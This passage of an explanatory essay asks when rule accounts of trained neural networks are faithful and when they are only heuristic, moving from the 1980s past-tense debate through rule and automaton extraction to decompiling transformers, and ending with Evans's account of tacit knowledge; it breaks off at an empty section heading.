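# When rule-based descriptions of trained neural networks are faithful and when they are only heuristic

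## The question, and five tests for a rule account

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. A training procedure adjusts the connections over many examples until the outputs are right, so no programmer writes out the network's behaviour step by step. Yet trained networks often behave as though they followed rules. A network that has learned to turn English verbs into the past tense may give *walked* for *walk* and *ricked* for the invented verb *rick*, and it is natural to say that it adds *-ed*. That may be a true account of how the network works, or only a convenient summary of its outputs. Psychologists and linguists argued about this difference in the 1980s, and one side produced a list of signs for telling the two apart.

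### Networks and rules

Each unit in a network has an activation, which is a number (in the simplest networks, 1 for on and 0 for off). Input units take their activations from the network's input and pass them along connections to other units. Every connection has a weight, positive or negative. A receiving unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and puts the total through a simple function, often a threshold, to get its own activation. The activations of the output units are the network's answer. Many networks also have "hidden" units between the input and output units. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out, all the units do much the same calculation, so what a network can do must depend mainly on its weights.

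A network's weights start at zero or at random values, and training adjusts them. The trainer presents an input, compares the output with the correct one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this many thousands of times. No rule is written into this procedure, and a printout of the finished weights contains no line that reads "add *-ed*". This proves little about whether the network follows rules, because the circuit diagram of a computer running a theorem-prover contains no visible rules or algorithms either, as Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988) observed in *On Language and Connectionism*.

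A symbolic rule is an instruction with a blank, or variable, in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of forming the progressive of any English verb by adding *-ing* to its stem, which he compares to an equation, prog = stem + ing. The variable accepts any verb, including one that nobody has used before. The regular past tense can be written as Past(*x*) = *x* + *ed*. Irregular verbs need specific rules, such as Past(*go*) = *went*, which block the general rule when both fit.

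Pinker and Prince insist that linguists posit rules more to break a complicated pattern into simpler components that feed one another than to explain how people inflect new words. For example, the ending sounds like *t* in *walked*, like *d* in *jogged*, and like an extra syllable in *sweated*. Linguists describe this with one rule that attaches the ending and another, not specific to the past tense, that adjusts its sound to the consonant before it, rather than with three past-tense rules. A rule account of a network describes it as a set of such rules or steps, so it usually makes a claim about what happens between input and output as well as about the output itself.

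Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, opposed the idea in cognitive science that thinking consists of following such rules. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, two leading critics of connectionism, classical models of the mind operate on symbols, whereas connectionists hope to get intelligent behaviour from systems that neither store nor manipulate structured strings of symbols.

### The past-tense network

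The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built the network at the centre of the argument. In their 1986 chapter *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, they set out to reproduce how children acquire the past tense without giving the model any rules.

They first had to encode words. A word is an ordered string of sounds, but a network's input is an unordered set of units that are on or off. So they broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds, with a marker for the word's edge. *Came* becomes edge-*k*-*a*, *k*-*a*-*m*, *a*-*m*-edge. Using one unit for each possible triple would have required more than 40,000 units each for input and output, and around two billion connections. They therefore described each sound by a few phonetic features and let each unit stand for a triple of features, such as "interrupted consonant, then vowel, then interrupted consonant". They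 kept 460 of the 1,210 possible feature triples. They also blurred the code by switching on many near neighbours of the correct units, so that what the network learned about one word would carry over to similar ones.

The result was a network with 460 input units, 460 output units, no hidden units, and a connection from every input to every output, which makes 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. For output unit *i* the total input, and the probability that the unit comes on, are

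net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* *aⱼ*  and  P(*aᵢ* = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ*)/T))

where *aⱼ* is the activation of input unit *j*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight from *j* to *i*, θ*ᵢ* is the unit's threshold and T is a constant that sets how random the response is. If an output unit stays off when it should be on, the training procedure adds 1 to the weight from every active input and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit comes on wrongly, the procedure does the reverse. It leaves correct units alone.

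Rumelhart and McClelland also built a toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs, small enough to check the weights by hand. They trained it on what they called the rule of 78. Every input turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output repeats the first two choices and swaps 7 for 8 or 8 for 7. A network of this size can store at most eight unrelated associations, but it handled all 18 pairs that the rule generates, because the weights that gave the right answer on some pairs also gave it on others. In a second run they made one pair an exception, so that the input 1-4-7 had to yield 1-4-7. With enough training, a single set of weights handled both the rule and the exception. Units 1 and 4 acquired strong positive weights to output 7 and strong negative ones to output 8, and other weights shifted to compensate, so that similar inputs such as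 1-5-7 still followed the rule.

For the full network they chose 506 verbs. They trained it for ten rounds on the ten most common, eight of them irregular, and then for 190 rounds on those ten plus 410 others, most of them regular. By the end it made almost no errors on these 420 verbs. They tested it on the remaining 86, which were rarer. It got over 90 per cent of the output features right, but that figure overstates its success, since a word with a tenth of its features wrong may not be a word. They then had the output assembled into strings of sounds and counted every candidate above a set strength. Of the 72 regular verbs in the test, 48 yielded only the correct past tense, 12 yielded the correct form and a wrong one, six yielded only wrong forms, and six (*jump*, *pump*, *soak*, *warm*, *trail* and *glare*) yielded no candidate strong enough to count. The wrong forms included *membled*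 for *mail* and *toureder* for *tour*. However, the network produced *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*, though it had not been trained on either verb, and it never used the wrong one of the three regular endings.

Rumelhart and McClelland used this small model to argue against the view that people store the rules of their language explicitly, in a code that is available to speech mechanisms but not to consciousness. They proposed that a mechanism can behave lawfully without containing any written rule, and borrowed the honeycomb as an illustration. A rule can describe its hexagons, but the hexagons form because wax balls press on one another. On this view a rule is nothing "more than a description of the language". In a 1987 passage that Pinker and Prince quote, Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that a system of rules may fit what such a network does, "at least approximately", but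 held that the finer detail of language requires models that refer to the underlying network. They also wrote that their whole network could be called a single large rule, or a store of rote associations that generalises on the fly, but that neither description is quite right.

They also claimed that the network went through the same stages of error as children do, and this became one of the most disputed parts of the work. Seidenberg and Plaut, looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won the overall debate. Pinker and Prince's analysis of what it would take for either side to be right doesn't depend on who won, and it applies to networks that have nothing to do with verbs.

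### Three ways for rules and networks to be related

Pinker and Prince distinguish three possibilities, and each implies something different about what an investigator would find on opening up the network.

In implementational connectionism, rules are built from networks. Small networks would carry out elementary operations, such as matching an input against memory or pairing a rule's input with its output, and the connections between them would have the same structure as the rule system. An investigator who knew the rules could use them as a guide to the network's structure. Some connectionists had already deliberately built such networks to run parts of the programming language LISP. Traditional theories of language would survive mostly intact, but they would need some revision because networks may make certain operations easy that theorists had thought difficult.

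In the opposite case, eliminative connectionism, the investigator would find no parts or states that stand for distinct pieces of knowledge, and would have to describe the machine in purely physical terms, such as the "energy landscape" defined by the activations of a large mass of units. Rules might still be useful for making quick predictions or conveying the gist, but they would not be literally true of the machine at any level. Pinker and Prince took Rumelhart and McClelland to be claiming this. Paul Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* defends a version of the idea that rules hold only approximately.

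The third possibility is called revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism. Here the investigator finds separable parts that carry meaning, and can predict behaviour from how they combine, but nobody would have guessed these parts from the behaviour alone. Pinker and Prince put the past-tense network itself in this class, whatever its makers said about it. One can extract an odd linguistic theory from it, in which a word is an unordered bag of feature triples and the "rules" replace some triples with others. One can check some of this theory's consequences without running the network. For example, the Australian language Oykangand distinguishes *albal*, "straight", from *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Both words break up into the same set of sound triples, so a network with this code cannot tell them apart, however long anyone trains it.

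The three-way division rests on a comparison with ordinary computers. Connectionists liked to compare rules to Newtonian physics and networks to quantum mechanics, meaning that the older theory is good enough for most purposes but strictly false. Pinker and Prince answer that nobody talks about software this way. A program and a circuit are "both exact descriptions at different levels of analysis". A rule can also describe a machine exactly even if the machine contains no written copy of the rule and no device to read one. Their simplest example is a network in which each input unit has a weight of 1 to its own counterpart in the output and 0 to everything else. "Copy the input" describes this network exactly, although the instruction isn't stored anywhere inside it.

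A rule account of a network is faithful if its parts and steps correspond to parts and states of the network that play the same causal roles. It is heuristic if it conveniently summarises or predicts the network's behaviour but corresponds to nothing in how the network produces that behaviour.

### The five tests

In describing the eliminative scenario, Pinker and Prince list what would be missing if rules were only a heuristic. The list takes up two sentences. It has no numbers and is entirely negative, a catalogue of things that nobody could find. Turned round and numbered, it gives five things to look for:

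1. Matching components: a principled mapping between parts of the network and the steps or memory stores of the rule account.
2. Matching intermediate states: states of the network that correspond to the stages a program passes through on its way to an answer.
3. Matching stages of growth: points in training at which one component of the program after another falls into place.
4. Matching patterns of breakdown: damage that takes out one component of the program and leaves the others.
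5. The same outputs, even in special cases.

Reading these as criteria is a loose inference. If rules are merely heuristic, the first four kinds of match do not exist, so finding one of them counts against the merely heuristic reading. It does not follow that a faithful account must show all of them. The fifth item is weaker still, because Pinker and Prince write only that outputs *could* differ in special cases, so a rule account might agree with the network on every input and still be heuristic.

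To illustrate the tests, suppose that someone has trained a network on English verbs and claims that it runs a two-step program for forming the past tense. The program first looks up the verb in a list of exceptions (*go*–*went*, *sing*–*sang*, *hit*–*hit*). If the verb is there, the program gives the stored form and stops. Otherwise, it adds *-ed*.

To test for components, a researcher would look for one part of the network that stores the exceptions and another that attaches the ending. Each part could be a single unit, a group of connections, or a pattern of activity spread over many units. In the toy network that learned the rule of 78, the copying and the swapping appear as separate blocks of weights, but the exception depends on adjustments throughout the table. In the full past-tense network, no single weight is used only for the regular rule or for any one irregular verb.

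The intermediate state in this program is the result of the lookup, "found" or "not found". The researcher would want the network to have an internal state that takes one value for *go* and *sing* and another for *walk* and *rick*. If the researcher forces that state to "not found" while the input is *go*, the network should output *goed*. Rumelhart and McClelland's network has no such state because it has no layer between input and output, so it goes from stem to past tense in one step.

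A network learning this program could pick up the exceptions one verb at a time. But the same *-ed* step handles every regular verb, so once the network had learned it, *rick* should become *ricked*, and all other new verbs should take the ending, at about the same point in training. A slow spread of the ending from familiar verbs to similar ones would fit the program badly.

Breakdown provides a similar test. If the list is destroyed, the network should produce *goed* and *hitted* but still get *walked* right. Destroying the *-ed* step should make it fail on *walk* but leave *went* intact. The contrasting pattern is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls graceful degradation, in which losing units makes all the responses somewhat less accurate but eliminates none of them. That pattern would give no evidence of two components.

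For the last test, the researcher would look for awkward verbs. The program adds *-ed* to any verb that is not on its list, even one that sounds like *sing*. Rumelhart and McClelland report that their model sometimes gives *crang* or *crung* as the past tense of the made-up verb *cring*. These answers, together with *membled* and the lack of a response to *jump*, show that the two-step program does not describe their network exactly.

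A network's failure to fit one set of rules does not show that no rules describe it. Pinker and Prince complain that examples such as the bees and their hexagons are appealing because people confuse attributing rules to a thing with attributing the wrong rules to it. By these tests, the program with a list and an ending describes the past-tense network badly, but the strange theory of feature triples describes it well. So a verdict always concerns a particular network and a particular rule account, and even then the tests can give different results. A network that had memorised every verb in the dictionary, including the regular ones, would match the two-step program on all of them, although no part of it would add *-ed*. A pocket calculator has circuits that carry out addition, but it gives the wrong answer when the sum has too many digits for its display.

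## Rules extracted from networks and how well they match the outputs

Agreement in outputs is the weakest of the five tests but the easiest to run, because it doesn't require looking inside the network. Researchers have used it since the early 1990s in rule extraction, the task of producing a short and accurate symbolic description of a trained network. *On connectionism and rule extraction* (Roy, 2002) gives two motives for this work. Engineers want to explain the decisions of networks whose logic is too complex to follow, while other researchers want to show that networks merely implement higher-level symbolic systems. Rules that predict the outputs may be all the engineers need, but they can't by themselves show that a network implements a symbolic system.

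### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. If D is the set of test inputs, N(*x*) the network's output for input *x*, and R(*x*) the output of the rules, then

fidelity = (number of *x* in D with R(*x*) = N(*x*)) / (number of *x* in D)

Accuracy, unlike fidelity, compares an output with the correct answer rather than with the network's output. If a network turns *go* into *goed*, a rule set that also gives *goed* gains fidelity but loses accuracy. A rule set can describe a network badly because it is more accurate than the network.

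Rules can match a high percentage of a network's outputs and still get much wrong about it. Suppose a network inflects 10,000 test verbs, and two researchers each propose rules for it. The plain rules are the two-step program described earlier, which looks the verb up in a list of exceptions and adds *-ed* if it isn't there. The rhyming rules use the same list, but among unlisted verbs they change the vowel of those that rhyme with *sing* (*cring* becomes *crang*), leave those ending in *t* or *d* unchanged, and add *-ed* to the rest. The network changes the vowel in unlisted verbs like *cring* and adds *-ed* to all other unlisted verbs.

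| Test verbs | Number | Matches, plain rules | Matches, rhyming rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, rhyming with *sing* | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Unlisted, ending in *t* or *d* | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Fidelity | | 99% | 99% |

On verbs like *cring*, the rhyming rules always match the network and the plain rules never do, yet both rule sets have the same overall fidelity of 99 per cent. They disagree with each other on 2 per cent of the test, the most that is possible at that fidelity. A smaller test could easily miss the problem with the plain rules, since a random sample of 100 test verbs has about a 37 per cent chance of including none that rhyme with *sing* (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reporting fidelity separately for each kind of input would help only if the researcher already suspected that verbs rhyming with *sing* were special.

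### Labels, weights and intervals

The simplest way to extract rules is to treat the network as a source of labels. The researcher collects inputs, which can include invented ones that weren't in the training data, and records the network's output for each. A standard rule-learning program, such as one that builds decision trees, then searches for rules that reproduce those outputs. This method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights, so it works for any network, but it would also return the same rules for two networks that reached the same outputs in different ways.

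Other methods start from the weights. Consider a unit with three inputs, each on or off, with weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and a threshold of 3. Any two active inputs push the total above 3 and no single one does, so the unit follows an n-of-m rule, "on if at least two of these three inputs are on". Such a rule is much more compact than a list of combinations. Writing out a rule that requires any five of ten conditions would take 252 separate "and" clauses. Towell and Shavlik (1993) extracted n-of-m rules from networks they had built from symbolic rules and then trained further. Alexander and Mozer (1995) compared a unit's actual weights with templates, which are idealised weight patterns that each correspond to a symbolic expression, and looked for the closest match.

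Extracted rules often fit the network imperfectly. If the three weights were 2.6, 1.7 and 1.2, the two-of-three rule would still be right for seven of the eight possible inputs. It would be wrong when only the second and third inputs are on, because their weights add up to only 2.9 and the unit would stay off. An error like this can grow as it passes through later layers.

One advantage of reading rules off units, rather than using the network as a source of labels, is that each rule corresponds to an identifiable part of the network. The rules can therefore be tested against the network's components as well as its outputs. But this approach depends on individual units meaning something. Thrun (1994) pointed out in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that in ordinary networks they typically don't, because the network spreads its information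 over many units. The methods work best on networks with few connections and on-off activations, and some researchers used special architectures or training procedures to get these properties.

McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky went furthest in that direction with RuleNet, a network they designed to learn explicit condition-action rules for manipulating strings of symbols. They periodically extracted rules from the network during training, wrote them back into it, and continued training. Finding rules in such a network is unsurprising, and we can infer little from it about networks that weren't designed to hold rules.

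Thrun developed validity interval analysis for ordinary networks. It gives each unit a range within which its activation must lie, then works out what those ranges imply for the other units. The rules have the form "if every input lies within these limits, the class is C". To prove a rule, Thrun assumes that some input within the limits gets a different class and uses the analysis to look for a contradiction.

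Suppose a single output unit has a total input of 4*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 1 and assigns class C whenever this total is positive. A proposed rule says that all inputs with *x*₁ between 0.8 and 1 and *x*₂ between 0 and 0.3 belong to class C. The smallest total within these limits is 4(0.8) − 2(0.3) − 1 = 1.6, so the rule holds for all of the infinitely many inputs it covers, and none of them needs to be tested. In a network with several layers, the analysis passes the limits forwards and backwards through the layers, narrowing them each time by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints. If no possible activations that would break the rule remain, the rule is proved. The analysis never proves a false rule, but it can fail to prove a true one because it treats each layer separately, which sometimes makes its limits too wide.

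Thrun tried this on a network that had learned from 8,192 examples how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. Some positions are unsafe because the arm would hit the table. He started from single arm positions and widened the limits around each one for as long as the proof still held. One of the resulting rules classed the arm as safe whenever the second joint angle was at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, whatever the other angles were. This rule alone covered 17.1 per cent of all joint positions. The first ten rules covered 30.2 per cent of the space on average, but the first thousand covered only 61.6 per cent and the first 10,000 only 84.4 per cent. The remaining positions lay near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where no finite number of such rules can cover everything.

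Within the space they cover, these rules have a fidelity of 100 per cent, even on untested inputs. But they are theorems only about what the network outputs. The network needn't contain any part that checks whether the second joint is below 90.5 degrees, and Thrun didn't claim that it did. He presented it as a strength that his method analyses the network as a whole and doesn't look for rules with the same structure. He also doubted that anyone would ever be able to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, writing that "neural networks are their own best description". The proof also doesn't guarantee that the rule is accurate, since the arm could still hit the table if the network has learned the arm's geometry wrongly.

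### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it computes a new hidden state, which is a list of numbers, from the old state and the symbol. The final state determines the network's answer, such as whether to accept or reject a string. The network resembles a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a table giving the next state for every combination of state and symbol. An automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

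To extract an automaton, researchers in the 1990s divided the space of hidden states into groups and treated each group as one state of the automaton. Omlin and Giles (1996) cut the range of every hidden unit into equal intervals. Starting from the network's initial state, they fed in each symbol, noted which group the new state fell into, and continued until they reached no new groups. They used a single sample from each group to determine the automaton's transitions from that group. Others let a clustering program choose the groups.

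John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that grouping a network's hidden states can produce an automaton even when the network doesn't work like one. Hidden states vary continuously, and tiny differences between them may affect later behavior, but the observer sees only which group each state falls into. The automaton's structure may therefore come from the observer's grouping.

An idealised network for checking parentheses illustrates the problem. Its hidden state is one number that starts at 1. Each opening parenthesis halves the number, each closing one doubles it, and the network accepts the string if the number ends at 1. (This example ignores strings that close a parenthesis before opening it.) The network can keep track of any depth of nesting. Suppose an observer sorts its states into four groups: near 1, near 1/2, near 1/4, and anything smaller. The first state to land in the last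 group is 1/8, and a closing parenthesis takes it to 1/4, so the observer records that transition for the whole group. The resulting automaton treats every depth beyond three as three, so it accepts four opening parentheses followed by three closing ones, which the network rejects. With ten groups, the observer would get a ten-state automaton that went wrong at a greater depth, because the number of states comes from the observer's grouping and not from the network.

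In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) developed a method that doesn't fix the grouping of the network's hidden states in advance. It uses L\*, a learning procedure that builds an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language. The second is whether the current automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample. Running the network on a string answers the first kind directly. To answer the second, Weiss and colleagues kept a rough grouping, starting with all the hidden states in one group, and compared the automaton from this grouping with the one from L\*. Where the two differed, they ran the relevant strings through the network. If L\*'s automaton was wrong, they had a counterexample. If the grouping was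 wrong, they split a group and tried again. Each state in the final automaton is therefore there because the network's behaviour on some specific input required it.

They tested the method on networks trained on random ten-state automata with a three-letter alphabet. With a 30-second limit, almost all the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155. Average fidelity was at least 99.8 per cent at every reported string length, including 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, Omlin and Giles's method, with each hidden unit's range cut into just two intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states, and its automata were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

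Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses, using about 44,600 strings nested up to 11 deep, until the networks classified every string correctly. They then ran L\* twice on each network, looking for counterexamples once with their own directed search and once with random strings. With random strings, the automata agreed with the two networks on 87.12 and 94.19 per cent of the training strings, but handled nesting only to depths of two and three. With the directed search, agreement rose to 99.98 per cent for both networks, and the automata handled nesting to a depth of eight. Deep nesting is rare among random strings, so random testing was a poor way to find the automata's errors.

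The search also found errors in the networks themselves. One of the parenthesis networks accepted an unbalanced string. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had made no errors on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, yet within seconds the search found that it wrongly accepted *25.net*. The automaton that L\* proposed for this network had 134 states and did little better than chance even on the training examples.

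This partly answers Kolen's objection. The observer no longer decides the number of states, and the search is likely to find a counterexample to an automaton that depends on a bad grouping. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the grouping and the automaton doesn't guarantee that either is equivalent to the network. The states of an L\* automaton also reflect how the network's outputs differ between strings. And if a network counted by halving and doubling a number, each counterexample would add one more level of nesting and the search would never end. In the parenthesis experiments, each counterexample did add exactly one level, and for one of the two networks the extraction ran out of time. The size of an automaton extracted under those conditions may depend on the time limit the researcher set.

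### Programs and rules from transformers

The networks in these experiments were small, and most recent work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text together. Its attention heads determine how much information each position takes from each of the others. The layers between the attention layers process each position separately.

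*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to turn ordinary trained transformers into programs. RASP is a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer, such as selecting positions and combining what is stored there. Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole network as a program in their own version of RASP. They prove that this translation is exact if layer normalisation, a rescaling step in the network, can be replaced with a simpler linear operation. The resulting program is far too long to read, so they remove lines that make little difference to the output and, where they can, replace learned tables of numbers with simple standard operations.

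They count a program as faithful if it matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. A match means that the two agree at every position that counted during training. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 50 symbols and compared programs with networks on random sequences of up to 150.

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network became a 56-line program and a four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Both reduced to the same three-line program, which counts the symbols and outputs the most common one. For copying a string without repeated symbols, the program records which symbol precedes each position, then finds the position preceded by the current symbol and outputs the symbol there. The program extracted from a network trained on parentheses nested up to four deep compares the number of opening and closing parentheses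 so far.

Extraction tended to succeed on networks that could handle sequences longer than those in training. Networks learned to do this on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and the researchers extracted programs for all eight. Both generalisation and extraction failed on the other three tasks, which were copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. On 17 simple formal languages, 14 networks handled longer strings, but only nine of these yielded programs. In the five failures, the network depended on its layer normalisation in a way that the linear replacement couldn't reproduce. The extraction worked for parentheses nested to depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, and it seems unlikely that only the network for depth 3 lacked a simple procedure. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can fail on a network that implements a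 short program, though they think this is uncommon.

The researchers call their results the most direct evidence so far that transformers implement simple RASP programs internally. Their evidence goes beyond matching outputs because they start from the weights, and each line of the first, enormous program corresponds to a path through the network. But the later simplifications have to pass only the 90 per cent test, so a program could fail on every input of a rare kind and still pass. Some lines also can't be explained by any standard operation. In the program for sorting numbers, the researchers interpreted one such line by inspecting its behaviour on twelve sample inputs.

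Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid much of this difficulty by changing the network, as McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky did with RuleNet. Training gradually forces each attention head in their Discrete Transformer to pick out a single earlier position, and each of the other modules typically handles just two numbers. They can then identify what a head does by checking it against a few patterns, such as "copy the value one place back", and fit a formula to each of the other modules. They report performance comparable to an earlier method for recurrent networks. They also found that different constraints on the architecture produced different but equivalent programs for the same task, so the program depends partly on the designer's choices.

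Actual language models are much harder to describe in this way. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had one language model write short Python programs to imitate the attention heads of others. A head's output is a table of weights between tokens, so they measured fidelity by how much the program's table overlapped with the head's. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of each pair of weights, divided by the sum of the larger. If a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a program gives them 1, 0 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 54 per cent. When they chose the best program in their collection for each head, the mean overlap was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79 per cent for Llama-3B.

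For 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent of those in TinyLlama, the best program was written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also suggests that a good overlap score isn't enough to identify one program as the description of a particular head.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced the heads' own attention weights with those computed by the programs. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000 per cent when only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads were replaced. A fairer comparison is with switching the heads off. In TinyLlama, this did no more damage than using the programs until about a quarter of the heads were affected. In GPT-2, the two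 methods gave nearly the same results on question-answering tests until about half were affected. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token and seem to contribute little, so matching them is easy and proves little. The programs did better than switching heads off once the replacements included heads that contributed more. Even for those heads, a program computes its weights directly from the text, whereas the head computes them from the output of earlier layers, so the program's steps need not resemble the head's.

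Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules that describe when individual features in GPT-2 small switch on. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An example of their basic rules is "if a Canadian city appeared earlier in the text and the current word is *speaks*, promote *English*". Around 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. They also found rules with exceptions. For example, one feature responds to the end of a web address, but much less if the word *twitter* has appeared.

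These exceptions show how much a rule's score depends on the choice of test inputs. Friedman and colleagues scored their basic rules on the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly and 100 random texts that didn't activate it at all. A text in which *twitter* has weakened the response is unlikely to be in the first group, and addresses will be rare in the second, so a rule that left out the exception could still score very well. The researchers found the exceptions by examining how features interact through the weights, and confirmed them in the first layer by adding the suppressing words to texts and seeing the activation fall.

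### Beyond the tested inputs

High fidelity on a sample of inputs supports predictions only about other inputs drawn in the same way. If a set of rules matches a network on all of 3,000 inputs drawn at random, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rules would disagree with the network on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs drawn in that way (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Huang and colleagues took six transformers that were at least 99.4 per cent accurate on sequences of up to 50 symbols. On sequences of more than 100, five got nothing right and the sixth also did badly. None of the six yielded a program when the program had to match the network at all lengths up to 150, but three did when it had to match only up to length 50. These programs stopped matching the networks on longer sequences, because layer normalisation, which had made little difference on short sequences, became important on long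 ones. Someone who tested only short sequences would have had a readable program with high fidelity and no sign that it would fail on longer ones. So a simplification can remove a part of the network that has little effect on any tested input but a large effect on others.

A proof like Thrun's can close this gap for the inputs it covers. But even perfect agreement on every possible input would not show how the network gets its answers. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about grammars, since two different systems of rules can generate exactly the same sentences. Huang and colleagues found something close to this in transformers. They trained ten of the same design, from different random starting points, to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. All ten learned to do it well, even on long strings. Seven of them yielded programs, four different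 ones in all. Among the programs from all their networks for this task, one stores information about triples of symbols, and another only looks up and combines earlier positions. Either program would presumably predict the outputs of most of these networks very well, including networks that work differently. To find out which steps a particular network takes, an investigator has to look at its weights or interfere with its activity while it runs, as interchange interventions do.

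## Tacit knowledge: one cause behind every case a rule covers

Quine raised his problem about grammars in 1970, as an objection to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky held that speakers have tacit knowledge of the grammar of their language, so that its rules guide what they say even if they can't state them. Quine accepted that rules can fit behaviour, meaning that they describe it correctly, and that people can consciously follow rules. He doubted that rules could also guide people who can't state them. If two sets of rules yield the same sentences and the speaker can state neither, what could make one of them the set the speaker uses?

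The same question arises for a trained network, whose weights contain no written rules. Philosophers of language worked out an answer in the 1980s. On their view, a system uses one of two equivalent sets of rules if its internal causes group the cases the same way those rules do.

### A language of 100 sentences

Gareth Evans (1981) explained this answer in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* using a miniature language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". So *Fa* means that John is bald.

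Two theories give the meanings of these sentences. The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence, such as "*Fa* is true if and only if John is bald". The structured theory has an axiom for each word, such as "*a* refers to John" and "*F* is true of a thing if and only if it is bald". It combines these axioms using the principle that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so nobody could choose between them by checking how a speaker understands the 100 sentences.

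The two theories differ in what they imply about the speaker's internal states. If the list theory describes the speaker's competence, there are 100 states, each responsible for understanding one sentence. If the structured theory describes it, there are 20 states, one for each word. Understanding any given sentence then involves two of these states, and each state is involved in understanding ten sentences.

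Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes two kinds of evidence that Evans thought would favour the structured theory. The first is that a speaker who has met *a* and *F* only in other sentences, such as *Ga* and *Fb*, should understand *Fa* on first hearing it. The second is the pattern of loss through forgetting, disease or injury. A speaker who loses the state for *a* should lose all ten sentences that contain it, and one who also loses the state for *F* should lose 19 in all, because *Fa* contains both. A speaker with 100 separate states could lose the same ten sentences only by coincidence. If ten sentences disappeared at random, the chance that they would all share a word is about one in 870 billion.

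Evans defined tacit knowledge in terms of dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* refers to John if, on hearing *a* combined with any predicate they understand, they are disposed to judge that the sentence is true just when John has the corresponding property. Evans required a single underlying state that causes all these judgements. If a disposition were only a pattern of behaviour, the definition wouldn't separate the two theories, because a speaker with 100 separate states would show the same pattern.

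This explains why Evans counted 20 states although the structured theory, as Wright sets it out, has 21 axioms. The extra axiom is the principle for combining names with predicates. Evans's definition already includes this principle in what it takes to understand each word, so it needs no state of its own. But a system could have a separate mechanism for combining words. If it lost that mechanism, it would still connect *a* with John and *F* with baldness but would understand none of the 100 sentences. The difference between 20 and 21 axioms can therefore correspond to a difference in how a system works.

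Tacit knowledge in this sense differs from belief. Evans compared it to the state of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can use that belief for many purposes, such as protecting a family or killing an enemy, but the rat's state leads only to avoidance. Similarly, a speaker's tacit knowledge of an axiom only helps the speaker understand sentences. Wright suspects that this comparison is decisive against treating the axioms as things that speakers believe. This distinction also means that crediting a network with tacit knowledge of a rule doesn't require claiming that the network has beliefs.

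Wright thinks evidence from learning and loss would be highly significant, but he questions whether it favours the structured theory. A defender of the list could keep all 100 axioms and add a hypothesis about causes, such as "one state takes part in understanding every sentence that contains *a*". The amended list would predict the same pattern of losses without any axiom about what *a* means.

This objection is fair, because evidence from loss shows which sentences depend on a state but not what the state contributes to them. Interventions can show more. Suppose a researcher could replace a speaker's state for *a* with a copy of the state for *b*. The structured theory predicts that the speaker would then take *Fa* to mean that Harry is bald and *Ga* to mean that Harry is happy, and likewise for the other eight sentences containing *a*. The amended list gives no reason to expect this. If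 its defender adds hypotheses until it does, the list becomes a longer statement of the structured theory.

### The same outputs from different causes

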